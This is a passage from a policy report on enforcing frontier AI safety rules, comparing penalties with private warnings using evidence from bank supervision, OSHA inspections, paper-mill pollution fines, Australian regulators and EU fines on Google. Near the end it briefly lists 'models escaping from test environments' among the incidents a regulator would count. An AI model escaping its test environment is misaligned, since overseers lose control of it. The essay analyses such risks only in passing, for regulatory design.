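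The shortage of skilled staff may be the most immediate problem. The team supervising Silicon Valley Bank was meant to have 20 people but had 15 in December 2022. The AI Office has 38 safety staff, fewer than four for each of the roughly ten companies on its safety list, and they have other work. Wills thinks governments can attract good people by offering them public service and real decisions to make. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* suggests an industry-funded body that could pay market wages and borrow researchers from the developers. Each company would have a seat on the board, however, so capture would be a bigger worry. In response, the paper proposes adding independent directors approved by the government, and points out that technology companies already influence policy through private lobbying.

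Wide discretion also lets officials treat similar companies differently, or make demands that no law mentions. A government could use it to put private pressure on a developer it disliked. *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* raises the concern that an agency created to prevent AI catastrophes would gradually start regulating how everyone uses AI. Wills would limit supervisors to the companies with the most capable systems and to the most serious risks. Requiring officials to give written reasons and letting developers appeal would help too, although a developer may hesitate to appeal against officials who will still be supervising it next year.

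### American regulators narrow private warnings

US bank regulators have recently accepted part of this criticism. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve published a memo telling examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and avoid "excessive attention to processes, procedures, and documentation", according to The Independent's *Federal Reserve releases new guidance for bank oversight* (2025). Michelle Bowman, who had replaced Barr as head of supervision, said this would make supervision more effective, fairer and more transparent. She was also cutting the regulatory staff by about 30%. Barr objected that examiners would find it harder to act before it was too late.

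The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, went further in August 2026. Their joint rule, OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), limits when examiners can send a binding private finding. National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision* explains the new categories:

| Response | What the examiner must show |
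|---|---|
| Observation, which the bank may ignore | A weakness too minor for a Matter Requiring Attention |
| Matter Requiring Attention | An imprudent practice that could reasonably be expected to cause material harm, or an actual breach of banking law |
| Enforcement action for an "unsafe or unsound practice" | An imprudent practice that has caused material harm to the bank, or is likely to harm it or the insurance fund |

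The agencies can also require a correction for minor breaches of the law without sending a Matter Requiring Attention. The rule took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

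Silicon Valley Bank's record partly supports both sides. The many findings about information technology suggest that examiners did need to focus. But the six findings of November 2021, though also about plans, limits and stress tests, concerned the bank's ability to survive heavy withdrawals. Requiring examiners to prove more before they act could lengthen delays like those the Federal Reserve's staff described.

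Bowman's latest change addresses delay more directly. In October 2026 she announced that the Federal Reserve would reorganise supervision into five regions, each with one accountable leader. According to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026), she was responding to an independent review of the Silicon Valley Bank failure and said that too many committees had slowed decisions and made it unclear who was responsible.

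AI supervisors would have trouble with a similar evidence rule, because much of AI safety consists of procedures. An official who found that a developer had skipped a test might have to show that material harm could reasonably be expected, which is what the test was supposed to find out. She could avoid that problem if the law required the test, because skipping it would then be a breach.

### Outside evaluators without official powers

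In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators might learn almost as much as a supervisor would, and they could start without new legislation. But they cannot impose sanctions. If a company ignored their advice, they could complain to its managers or, if their terms allowed it, to the public or a regulator.

The evaluators would be more useful if a regulator could act on their findings. Wells Fargo also hired outside reviewers, and it had a strong reason to satisfy them because the Federal Reserve would not lift the cap without their review. An AI regulator could similarly refuse to end a restriction until an evaluator confirmed that the developer's controls worked. It would have to prevent the developer from replacing an evaluator because of an unfavorable finding.

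### Supervising the missed test

A supervisor who knew the developer's framework and the model's launch date would ask for the results of the biological weapons test before release. If the company had forgotten to run the test, this request would probably be enough to get it done. The supervisor would then send a private finding that required a better checklist. No penalty would be needed, because the model would not yet have reached the public.

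Under continuous supervision, the supervisor could interview the people who planned the launch and delay it until they had done the test. The manager who wanted to save two weeks would then not save them by skipping the test, and no one would have to calculate a fine. The supervisor should also tell the board, in writing, that a manager had tried to skip a required test. If it happened again, the supervisor could issue a public order or limit the training of new models.

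Continuous supervision would make concealment riskier for the company, since its staff would have to tell the same story in meetings, interviews and documents. Concealment would still be possible, because supervisors rely on the company to find and organise most of what they read and can't check every log. If they discovered a lie, they should stop handling the matter privately and seek a civil penalty or refer it to a prosecutor. A supervisor who had worked with the company for years might be reluctant to do that, so it would be safer for an official outside the team to decide.

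## Whether penalties change behaviour more than warnings do

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings when it failed, but one bank's failure can't show whether fines would have worked better. Researchers need many companies and countable breaches to find out, so much of the best evidence comes from studies of factory injuries and water pollution. That evidence mostly favours penalties over warnings, though it is weaker than some of the figures suggest.

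### Safety inspections with and without a fine

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces and can fine employers. *Does Regulatory Enforcement Work?* (Gray and Scholz, 1993) followed 6,842 large manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1985. Injuries at a plant fell by 22% in the few years after an inspection that led to a penalty. Inspections without a penalty appeared to have no effect, according to the working-paper version, *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?* Across the whole sample, OSHA's enforcement reduced injuries by only about 2%, probably because it penalised few plants in any one year.

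This doesn't quite prove that the fines made the difference. OSHA nearly always imposed a penalty when an inspector found a serious violation, so the fined plants were also the ones with serious hazards to fix. Fixing those hazards might have reduced injuries just as much if the inspector had only given a warning. A better test would be to fine a random half of a group of plants with the same violations.

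Many of the inspections without a penalty were also superficial. For most of the period, an inspector on a routine visit first checked the plant's injury records and left if its injury rate was below the manufacturing average. The comparison was therefore partly between full inspections and checks of injury records.

Gray and Mendeloff (2002), in *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries*, extended the study to 1998, several years after OSHA had begun to phase out the records checks. Inspections without a penalty still had no significant effect. But the effect of inspections with a penalty had shrunk too:

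| Period | Fall in injuries after a penalty, simple estimate | Fall in injuries, adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–85 | 15% | 22% |
| 1987–91 | 8% | 15% |
| 1992–98 | 1% | About 7% |

The adjusted estimates allow for the possibility that OSHA tended to inspect plants where injuries were already getting worse. The last one is preliminary and comes from only 860 plants, nearly all large.

Gray and Mendeloff could not fully explain the decline. Employers may already have been taking safety more seriously because compensating injured workers was becoming more expensive, so a fine added little incentive. If so, penalties change behaviour most where a company has few other reasons to fix the problem.

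They also cite an earlier finding that inspections prompted by a worker's complaint depended less on penalties for their effect than routine inspections did. Perhaps the inspector knows from the complaint where to look, and the employer knows that someone on the staff is prepared to talk. A warning might therefore work better after a complaint than after a routine visit.

Other researchers have looked at these questions in several countries. Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016), in *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement*, sifted 11,947 search results and kept 43 studies. The Institute for Work & Health, where Tompa is a senior scientist, described the main findings before publication:

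- Strong evidence that inspections with a citation or penalty reduce injuries.
- Moderate evidence that inspections without penalties do not.
- Moderate evidence that a workplace's first inspection improves compliance the most, and later ones much less.
- No evidence that advisory visits have an effect, although Tompa thought more intensive advice needed further study.

A citation is a formal finding that the employer broke a rule. Because the review groups citations with penalties, it can't show how much of the effect comes from the money and how much from the finding.

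Mischke, Verbeek and colleagues were more cautious in their review, *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, and saw an urgent need for better studies, such as randomised trials.

### Inspections chosen at random

Random selection helps isolate the effect of inspections because inspectors normally choose workplaces for reasons that may also affect later injuries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces it had not picked. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs, sales or a company's chances of survival.

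The true effect on injuries could plausibly be from about 2% to 18%. The study was not a full randomised experiment, according to the Department of Labor's appraisal of the paper, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. The researchers didn't have the list from which the state drew its random sample, so they found similar firms themselves. Every firm in the study had only one site, unlike a multinational company.

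The same researchers later studied a federal programme in which OSHA drew lots to decide which workplaces to inspect among those with two to four times the average injury rate. The study covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010, according to Arnold Ventures, which funded it. Being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3% over the year of the inspection and the next three years. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

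The 3% figure probably underestimates the effect of an inspection, because OSHA never inspected about a fifth of the chosen workplaces in those four years and did inspect about a quarter of those not chosen within three years. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reported 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, a 9% reduction. It also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where it could expect to prevent the most, instead of choosing at random.

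These two studies are the most reliable on whether inspections work. They show that a visit from an inspector who can impose a fine probably reduces injuries by several percent. Because neither study randomised the penalties, we can't tell from them what the same inspector would achieve with only a warning letter.

### Effects on companies that were not punished

The strongest direct evidence that fines change behaviour more than warnings do comes from paper mills. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) used records from 1988 to 1996 on 217 large American mills under 23 regulators. Each mill had a legal limit on its discharges into the water and had to report them every month. Just under half of the mills exceeded a limit at least once, but in an average month a little over 2% did.

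Shimshack and Ward estimated that a fine on one mill reduced the chance of a violation across all the mills in that state by about 64% in the following year and about 27% in the year after that. The other mills improved almost as much as the one that was fined. Their managers seem to have concluded that they could be fined too.

Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect. They were more serious than a telephone call from an inspector, so a mere warning would presumably have done no better. An additional inspection also had much less effect than an additional fine.

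The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Only eight of the 23 regulators fined any mill for exceeding these limits, so the estimate depends heavily on a few places. The study controls for differences between states, years and mills, but a regulator that starts to impose fines may become stricter in other ways at the same time. Mills might also have responded to fines by underreporting their pollution instead of reducing it.

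Shimshack and Ward checked for false reporting by comparing the figures mills submitted when an inspector was present with those they submitted at other times, and found no significant difference. Employees who falsified a report could go to prison, which gave them a strong personal reason to be honest.

A regulator can also influence other companies through publicity. From 2009, OSHA sent a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever a fine exceeded a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Workplaces with fines just above and just below the cutoff had probably committed similar breaches, but only those above it received the publicity. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) uses this difference to separate the effect of the press release from that of the fine.

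After an OSHA press release, other workplaces in the same industry within about three miles had 73% fewer violations, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. The effect was smaller further away but still noticeable at 31 miles. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. A former head of OSHA told him that companies' lawyers said their clients feared a press release more than a fine.

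The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) found that publicising employers' violations worked only where unions were strong. Most likely, workers who read about a nearby employer's violations asked for improvements, and their own employers gave way only where workers had bargaining power.

Johnson's study makes penalties and warnings harder to compare, because OSHA's press releases changed the behaviour of companies it had not fined. A published warning might have some of the same effect. But OSHA only publicised cases with large fines, so the study can't show whether a warning would get as much attention.

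### How much the size of the penalty matters

Becker's model implies that companies should respond to both the size and the likelihood of a fine. In practice, increasing a penalty seems to change behaviour much less than imposing one at all. *Analyzing the Equity and Efficiency of OSHA Enforcement* (Gray and Scholz, 1991) found that small fines reduced injuries as much as large ones and took inspectors considerably less time. For the paper mills, a 1% larger fine reduced violations by only 0.11%. If that pattern held for bigger changes, doubling a fine would reduce violations by about 7%, compared with 64% for imposing one more fine.

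One explanation is that fines work mainly by getting managers' attention. Gray and Scholz thought this fitted their results better than a narrow theory of deterrence. On this view, even a small fine leads a plant manager to look into what went wrong, find other hazards and fix those too.

Surveys of Australian businesses also suggest that the severity of a penalty matters less than how likely firms think enforcement is. Parker and Nielsen (2011), in *Deterrence and the Impact of Calculative Thinking on Business Compliance*, studied how firms managed their compliance with competition and consumer law shortly before Australia raised its penalties for cartels. A firm's size, resources and management style also mattered, as did its belief that compliance was good for business. Parker and Nielsen concluded that higher sanctions alone were unlikely to improve compliance.

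*What Do Australian Businesses Really Think of the ACCC* (Parker and Nielsen, 2007) probably describes the same survey. The questionnaire went to companies with at least 100 employees, and about 45% of them replied. The researchers asked for the most senior person responsible for compliance. This is an obvious weakness, because that person can describe the company's training and procedures but may not know what a sales manager would do to earn a large bonus.

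Research on corporate crime gives less reason to expect penalties to work. Parker and Nielsen quote Sally Simpson's 2002 literature review, in which she concluded that the risk of formal punishment does not affect most corporate decision-makers. They also note that most of the studies they cite on cooperative enforcement found a mix of cooperation and deterrence effective. That finding supports combining the two, as Ayres and Braithwaite recommend, but doesn't show which should come first.

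It is not settled whether the certainty of a penalty affects compliance more than its severity. *Certainty of Punishment*, a paper on environmental compliance, points out that earlier studies of regulatory compliance, including the one on paper mills, estimated the two effects separately and did not formally compare them.

Harsh treatment may be more useful when the regulator saves it for repeat offenders. Under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency can label a plant that keeps breaking the rules a "high priority violator", which brings closer scrutiny. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) models how a plant decides when to invest in cleaner equipment, knowing that further violations will bring harsher treatment. The sample was 107,705 plants, according to a summary by Figueiredo.

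Blundell and colleagues then used the model to estimate that, without escalation, pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same. Keeping damage at its current level would require total fines to rise by 519%. Escalation works with lower fines because a plant with a clean record has something to lose, so the regulator can be lenient about a first violation without giving up much deterrence.

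These figures support the enforcement pyramid, but they come from a simulation, since the agency never stopped escalating. They also describe a regulator that escalates, so one that only issued repeated warnings would not get this benefit.

### What applies to frontier developers

Nobody could repeat the paper-mill study on frontier developers, because there are too few of them. Suppose there were ten, and each had a 2% chance of a detected breach in any month, roughly as the mills did. The regulator would expect to detect 2.4 breaches a year. A fine as effective as the average one in the study would reduce that to about 0.9. But even if the fine had no effect, about three years in ten would have no more than one detected breach by chance, so the regulator could easily conclude that the fine had worked when it hadn't.

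Of these findings, the one that companies learn from fines on other companies probably applies best to AI developers. The mills responded to a neighbour's fine because they learned something about their regulator from it. Every frontier developer would hear about a fine on OpenAI within hours, and their lawyers would read the decision. But they would mostly learn about the regulator that imposed the fine. A European fine might make developers more careful about the EU AI Act without helping them much to predict what California's attorney general would do.

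There is less reason to think the same percentages would apply. OSHA's penalties had much weaker effects in plants with more than 500 employees, and frontier developers are large companies with many lawyers. A mill could also judge a neighbour's fine against years of similar cases, but a developer might decide that the first AI fine was a special case, particularly if it followed a famous incident such as the Hugging Face hack.

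The finding that formal notices achieve little without fines probably applies to simple, countable duties, such as publishing a training-data summary or reporting an incident on time. These duties resemble a discharge limit because the regulator can tell whether a company has complied and how often it has failed before. If the Commission kept writing to companies about missing summaries but never fined any, the experience of the mills suggests the letters would soon have little effect.

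A public warning from Brussels about a serious risk from a leading AI model would be international news, whereas a notice to a paper mill may never have reached anyone outside the industry. Customers might delay contracts, and staff might ask awkward questions. Johnson's finding about unions could apply to AI companies even though unions are rare there, because experienced AI researchers are hard to replace and can easily find other jobs. Publicity would add most when outsiders don't yet know about the breach, as with a skipped test, and much less after an incident that has already been widely reported.

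The finding that small fines work as well as large ones almost certainly does not apply to deliberate breaches. Employers that prevent injuries save money on compensation and lost working time, so a small fine only has to push them towards something partly in their own interest. A developer that skips a test to launch two weeks early might gain €77 million, on the assumptions used earlier, and would save nothing by running the test. A small fine would get the attention of the manager responsible, but he already knew about the test and had decided it wasn't worth the delay.

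A forgotten test is closer to the factory hazards. Nobody made the mistake in order to gain from it, and senior managers may not know about it until the regulator writes to them. A modest penalty might be enough to make them check what else is missing from the release checklist. A formal finding of breach might do the same without a fine, but the workplace studies can't separate the effect of the finding from the effect of the fine.

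The evidence on repeated inspections gives a mild reason to doubt the value of continuous supervision. If most of the benefit comes from the first visit, later meetings between a supervisor and a developer may achieve little. But this evidence may apply less to AI developers than to factories. A factory's machines change slowly, so a second inspection finds fewer new hazards, while a frontier developer builds a new model every few months, and each one may have dangers that the last did not.

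Escalation should work for breaches that a company can repeat, such as late reports or small departures from its safety framework. But Scholz's game and the estimates for air pollution both assume that the regulator can safely wait for the next round, so they don't apply to breaches whose harm cannot be undone.

None of the studies measures whether penalties prevent rare disasters. The workplace studies counted injuries, so they could check whether enforcement reduced actual harm. An AI regulator would have to count things like missed tests, late reports and models escaping from test environments, and hope that fewer of these meant a lower risk of catastrophe. That seems plausible for escapes, but a developer could file every report on time and still release a dangerous model.

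If a developer's reported incidents fell by two-thirds after a large fine, the regulator would not know whether the company had become safer or was just reporting less. Paper mills had to measure and report their discharges every month, but a developer has much more control over whether anyone records a near miss. The regulator could use the same check that was used for the mills, comparing what developers report while outside evaluators are on site with what they report at other times.

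## Whether regulators act against a few large companies

Fines deter companies only if the regulator is willing to impose them. Most of the regulators in the paper-mill study never fined a mill for exceeding its limits, and a regulator that oversees a few rich companies may be even more reluctant. Some of the best evidence comes from Australia, where two researchers compared most of the main business regulators in the 1980s and a public inquiry later criticised one regulator for being too soft on the largest banks.

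### Convictions at 96 Australian agencies

Grabosky and Braithwaite visited 96 agencies for *Of Manners Gentle*, from mine inspectorates to the central bank, mostly in 1984. To compare how tough the agencies were, they counted the convictions each had obtained in the three years from 1981 to 1984.

Agencies with few companies to regulate rarely took them to court. None of the nine agencies with fifty or fewer companies obtained a conviction, while the median for agencies with over 1,000 companies was about 30. Company size seemed to matter too. The median was 0.2 convictions per 100 staff for the 16 agencies that regulated mostly large companies, compared with 33 for the other 71 agencies with usable figures.

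Grabosky and Braithwaite offer two explanations. One is that regulators have close relationships with the companies. An inspector who meets the same mine manager every month can often get a repair done by asking, and a prosecution might end that cooperation. The other is corporate power, since large companies are formidable opponents in court and in politics. The Trade Practices Commission, which enforced competition law, was the only agency with a clear policy of pursuing big business first. It lost a case against Australia's largest transport companies and then, facing legal costs larger than its annual budget, decided not to appeal.

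The data cannot fully separate these explanations, because every agency that regulated mostly large companies also had inspectors in regular contact with them:

| Companies the agency regulated | Inspectors in regular contact with the same companies? | Agencies | Median convictions per 100 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly large | Yes | 16 | 0.2 |
| Mostly large | No | 0 | – |
| Small or mixed | Yes | 20 | 35.5 |
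| Small or mixed | No | 48 | 37.0 |

Among agencies that regulated small companies or a mix of sizes, regular contact made almost no difference, which supports the explanation based on corporate power. But agencies that regulated few companies still obtained fewer convictions after the researchers controlled for company size, which supports the explanation based on close relationships. Grabosky and Braithwaite thought both explanations were probably true. The central bank, for example, never prosecuted the large banks, which were both powerful and well known to its officials.

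Large companies might also break the law less often. Of the officials interviewed, 60% thought large companies were more likely to comply and only 3% thought small ones were. They said large companies worry more about their reputation and can afford their own compliance staff. The study has no data on breaches, so it cannot show whether the officials were right.

Several other plausible explanations failed. The researchers had expected more convictions from agencies that:

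- had greater legal powers;
- made their decisions centrally, instead of leaving them to inspectors;
- had no history of political interference in enforcement;
- looked for breaches themselves, instead of waiting for complaints;
- stood alone, instead of belonging to a larger department;
- were new, or worked in states without a long history of conservative government.

None of these made a clear difference. The result for legal powers suggests that stronger AI laws may not by themselves produce tougher enforcement. Hiring inspectors from industry made no difference either, once the researchers allowed for the size of the agency. An AI regulator may therefore be able to recruit from frontier developers without becoming more lenient. However, inspectors who had worked in mines were probably not hoping to return for several times their salary, as inspectors from AI developers might be.

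The study is more than 40 years old. It counts only criminal convictions, so it may not describe a regulator that relies on civil penalties, as the European Commission does with AI developers. It also compares how often agencies punished companies but doesn't measure how well the companies behaved, so a mine inspectorate with no convictions could have overseen safe mines or dangerous ones.

The finding about the nine agencies is also less striking because an agency with few companies has few potential defendants. If an agency with 10,000 companies obtains 30 convictions in three years, then at the same rate per company, nine agencies with 50 companies each would expect between one and two convictions in total, and would have about a one-in-four chance of none. Grabosky and Braithwaite thought they could ignore this because every agency faced more offences than it could prosecute. They cite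 a survey in which 32% of petrol pumps in Canberra and its surrounding territory gave short measure, but their argument is weaker for an industry of ten companies.

The AI Office has few companies to watch and a slow procedure to follow, so the absence of fines in its first four months of enforcement doesn't show that it is timid. The gap between 0.2 and 33 convictions is harder to explain away, because a large company has more sites and staff than a small one, and so more chances to break a rule.

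### Powerful agencies that rarely use their powers

Grabosky and Braithwaite also grouped the agencies by their policies. They called one group of 17 the "benign big guns", because its core members had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. The central bank could take over a bank or seize its gold. The Life Insurance Commissioner could take away an insurer's licence, and two state regulators could shut down oil rigs. (The group came out of a statistical procedure and had some odd members, including the Patents Office.)

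The Australian Broadcasting Tribunal was a typical case. A lawyer for a consumer group described its approach as "regulation by raised eyebrows". The Tribunal had never revoked or suspended a station's licence for breaking its standards. Apart from adding conditions to some licences, the most it had done was renew five radio stations' licences for one year instead of three and cut a television station's renewal by six months.

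If a regulator never uses a power, companies may always comply because of the threat, or they may have realised the regulator will never carry it out. There are no convictions to count in either case, and Grabosky and Braithwaite left open which was true of their big guns. Knowing how quickly companies fix a problem after the regulator privately asks them to would help distinguish the two. The threat is probably working if a developer takes a week, and probably not if it takes a year and asks for two extensions.

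The European Commission could become a benign big gun because it can withdraw an AI model from the market but may never want to. But unlike the broadcasting tribunal, it can also fine companies any amount up to the legal maximum, so it has less excuse for doing nothing about a moderately serious breach.

### Australia's banks and the policy of going to court

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) regulates companies and financial services, including how banks treat their customers. In December 2017 the government set up a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, into misconduct in the financial services industry, led by Kenneth Hayne. ANZ, for example, acknowledged that more than 10,000 of the bank's customers had paid for annual financial reviews that it never provided.

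Hayne's interim report of September 2018 found that ASIC rarely went to court and usually negotiated when it discovered misconduct (long extracts in West, 2018, *Hayne says banks have corporate watchdog in the bag*). A bank might sign an enforceable undertaking, a formal promise to the regulator, in which it admitted only that ASIC had reasonable "concerns". Or it might pay an infringement notice without admitting anything, and ASIC could then not sue or prosecute it over the same breach. Over ten years these notices cost the major banks less than A$1.3 million in total. The regulator responsible for the banks' financial soundness never went to court, according to the extract in The Conversation.

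Hayne objected mainly that ASIC seemed to start by asking "How can this be resolved by agreement?" He thought it should first have asked whether it could prove a breach and, if so, why seeking a penalty would not be in the public interest. He also thought the negotiations took far too long, because ASIC often gave banks extra time without checking that they needed it. Responsive regulation also starts with persuasion, but according to Hayne, ASIC seldom escalated.

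ASIC had some excuses. The University of Queensland pointed out that settlements avoid the cost, delay and uncertainty of taking on a rich opponent, but added that they neither deter misconduct nor seriously punish it. The law was also weak. In the speech *ASIC’s approach to enforcement after the Royal Commission*, ASIC commissioner Hughes (2019) explained that until March 2019 there was no penalty for breaching some of banks' most basic duties to their customers. The weak law can't be the whole explanation, because Hayne found that even where ASIC could have asked a court for a penalty, it had accepted much less.

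In October 2018 ASIC adopted a policy called "why not litigate?". Once it was satisfied that a breach had probably occurred and that pursuing it would be in the public interest, its officials had to ask why they should not go to court. Hughes said this did not mean suing over everything. The law firm Jones Day (2019) still called the policy overly rigid and thought ASIC could spend the time and money better elsewhere.

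ASIC became more active. In the year to June 2019 it increased its enforcement investigations by 20%, and those involving the six largest financial firms by 51%. It also brought noticeably more court cases, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Many of these were uncontested, which suggests that large companies don't always fight to the last appeal. In 2021 Commonwealth Bank had to pay a court penalty of A$7 million for overcharging interest, according to ASIC's summary of its actions after the inquiry. That is more than five times what all the major banks had paid in infringement notices over ten years, though still small for a large bank.

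ASIC also lost some important cases. Australia's highest court ruled against it four to three in a case about credit for customers in remote communities. In August 2019 a federal judge dismissed its case against Westpac over the bank's checks on borrowers. The New Daily (2018) had reported that Westpac agreed to pay A$35 million in what appears to be the same dispute. If so, the bank had agreed to a large penalty for conduct that a judge later found was not a breach. A settlement can therefore be too harsh as well as too lenient, because no court has tested the regulator's view of the law. AI laws are newer than Australian lending law, so regulators enforcing them should expect to lose some early cases too.

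The policy lasted less than three years. In August 2021 ASIC left it out of its new corporate plan, as *Dissecting ASIC's enforcement approach after conspicuous omission* reported. In *ASIC ditches ‘why not litigate’ stance as government prioritises economy*, Matthews (2021) linked the change to the government's focus on recovering from the pandemic. ASIC also had a new chair and a new statement of what the government expected from it. An ASIC official told Investor Daily that no mantra could capture the subtlety of enforcement, and that ASIC could never investigate everything brought to its attention.

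That official had a point, since "why not litigate?" gives little help in choosing between 50 cases when there is money for 20. But the timing suggests that politics mattered at least as much. A public inquiry made ASIC tougher within weeks of publishing its interim report, and a government with other priorities helped to reverse the change. The figures don't show whether the banks treated their customers better while ASIC was tougher.

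### Fining companies with a powerful home government

Most frontier developers are American, so a European regulator also has to consider how the US government will react. The EU has some experience of this from the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which applies to a small group of mostly American companies. According to Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026), the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in 2025. The Google fine of July 2026 was the third case.

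Google's €890 million in fines consisted of €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for stopping app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers elsewhere. The Commission had sent its preliminary findings in March 2025. IO+'s *Google ordered to pay €890M in EU antitrust ruling* (2026) explains that the Commission gave Google extra time in 2026 to improve its proposals, and said that Google had made "substantial progress" by the time it imposed the fines. Supporters of persuasion could credit the talks for this progress, though supporters of deterrence could reply that Google only started making changes because it knew a fine was coming.

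The Commission fined Google even though President Trump had threatened to respond with "substantial additional tariffs" on European goods (Ziady, 2026, *Europe fines Google $1 billion for ‘harming’ rivals in a first*). Three companies in this small group have now been fined, a very different record from that of the nine Australian agencies. This shows that enforcement is possible even when there are only a few companies to regulate and a foreign government is hostile.

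The threat may still have made the fines smaller. The DMA allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeat breaches, according to Outlook India's *Power Play*. Google's parent company has an annual turnover of well over $300 billion, so the limit for a first breach was over $30 billion. The two fines together came to about $1 billion. In 2018, the Commission fined Google €4.3 billion over its Android system under older competition law. But that case involved different conduct and a different law, and the Commission said it based the new fines on how serious the breaches were and how long they lasted. Outsiders also can't see which cases the Commission delayed or dropped because of the threat.

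Tariffs put pressure on a regulator by hurting businesses that have no part in the case. If a new tariff cost European exporters €5 billion a year, more than five times the Google fine, carmakers and cheese producers would ask the Commission why they had to pay for a dispute about search results. The Commission also runs the EU's trade policy, so it has to deal with the retaliation as well as decide on the fine.

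The US government might react as strongly to a small fine as to a large one. If so, a small fine would be the Commission's worst choice, because it would provoke the same reaction and deter little. This is a reason to bring fewer cases against American developers and seek substantial penalties in those it does bring.

The Commission would also be easier to defend if it treated European and Chinese developers the same way as American ones. It has sent information requests to several Chinese companies, which helps. If it fined OpenAI for skipping a required test but sent the French developer Mistral only a friendly letter for the same breach, Washington's complaint that the EU aims its laws at American companies would be much more convincing.

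Finally, a fine can take years to become final. The EU's highest court rejected Google's last appeal over the Android fine on 2 July 2026, eight years after the Commission's decision, and Google says it will appeal against the new fines too. The orders that came with the new fines may affect Google sooner. Google had 60 days to change its practices or it could face extra penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for every day of delay. The Commission has no clear power to impose daily penalties on the provider of an AI model, so a developer has more reason to delay than Google does.

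### Making it harder for a regulator to do nothing

Several reforms might make regulators less reluctant. The evidence for them is thin, because hardly anyone has compared similar regulators with and without them.

A regulator can start by writing down when it will seek a penalty. Only 18 of the 96 Australian agencies had a written policy that said when prosecution was likely. Grabosky and Braithwaite don't list a written policy among the features that went with more convictions, so having one may not have mattered much. What the policy says could matter more. The Trade Practices Commission, whose policy gave priority to cases against big business, won average fines of A$16,630, more than ten times those of any other agency. But that is one agency, and it may have enforced a stricter law.

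ASIC's experience suggests that a policy is easy to abandon if the regulator can leave it out of its next plan. A legislature could instead put the policy's main points in the statute. For example, the law could require the AI Office to decide whether to seek a fine within three months of confirming a missed safety test, and to record its reasons. The office could still be lenient, but it could not leave the case undecided.

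Rotating staff between companies might weaken close relationships. In the 1980s, 23 of the Australian agencies had some safeguard against corruption, such as rotating staff or sending two officers to certain meetings, and these agencies obtained more convictions. But Grabosky and Braithwaite suspected that tough enforcement led to the safeguards, because it gave companies more reason to offer bribes and agencies more reason to guard against them. Their figures also give little reason to expect much from rotation, since regular contact made almost no difference where companies were small or mixed. Some agencies rejected rotation because they relied on inspectors who knew the companies well. An AI regulator has few experts, so it would lose a good deal each time one had to start again with an unfamiliar developer.

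A separate enforcement team is probably more promising, because its members do not have to keep working with the company afterwards. Hayne's *Final Report* (2019) recommended keeping ASIC's enforcement staff away from its routine contacts with banks as far as possible, and ASIC set up an Office of Enforcement that also took charge of enforcement decisions. ASIC's investigations increased, but this is weak evidence that the change worked, because much of the increase probably came before the new office existed. New South Wales also gave mine accidents to a separate unit and obtained many more prosecutions, but mine operators then became less willing to share information.

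The AI Office could avoid some of that loss by separating the decisions but not all the staff. The technical experts who talk to a developer could record what happened, and an official who never meets the company could decide whether to seek a fine. The experts could then honestly tell the developer that the decision wasn't theirs.

Requiring regulators to publish their reasons for not acting would expose those that had no good reason. Officials at 26 of the Australian agencies described political interference in enforcement, and Grabosky and Braithwaite proposed that a minister who stops a case should have to announce it in the official gazette. Secrecy was the usual practice at the time. Under Tasmania's environmental law, the only offence punishable by prison was disclosing information without authorisation, so an official who revealed a company's pollution risked a harsher penalty than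 the polluter.

For AI, it might be enough to publish a short notice that a developer released a model without a required test, that it ran the test three weeks later with satisfactory results, and that the regulator decided not to seek a fine. The regulator could leave out the developer's name if the breach was minor, though with ten companies most people in the industry would guess it. A regulator might also stop opening investigations into doubtful cases so that it doesn't have to explain why it dropped them. According to AICD, the Australian institute for company directors, Hayne recommended another check, an independent body to review the regulators' performance regularly. Such a body could look at the cases a regulator never opened, which would reduce this problem.

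Finally, the law can let someone other than the regulator bring the case. The Australian tobacco case shows that this can work when a regulator gives in, but also that the group that sues may risk bankruptcy. Only 14 of the 96 agencies had ever actively supported people suing a company. A law could protect a responsible group from paying the company's legal costs if it loses, which would make the right to sue much more useful to an organisation like the Midas Project.

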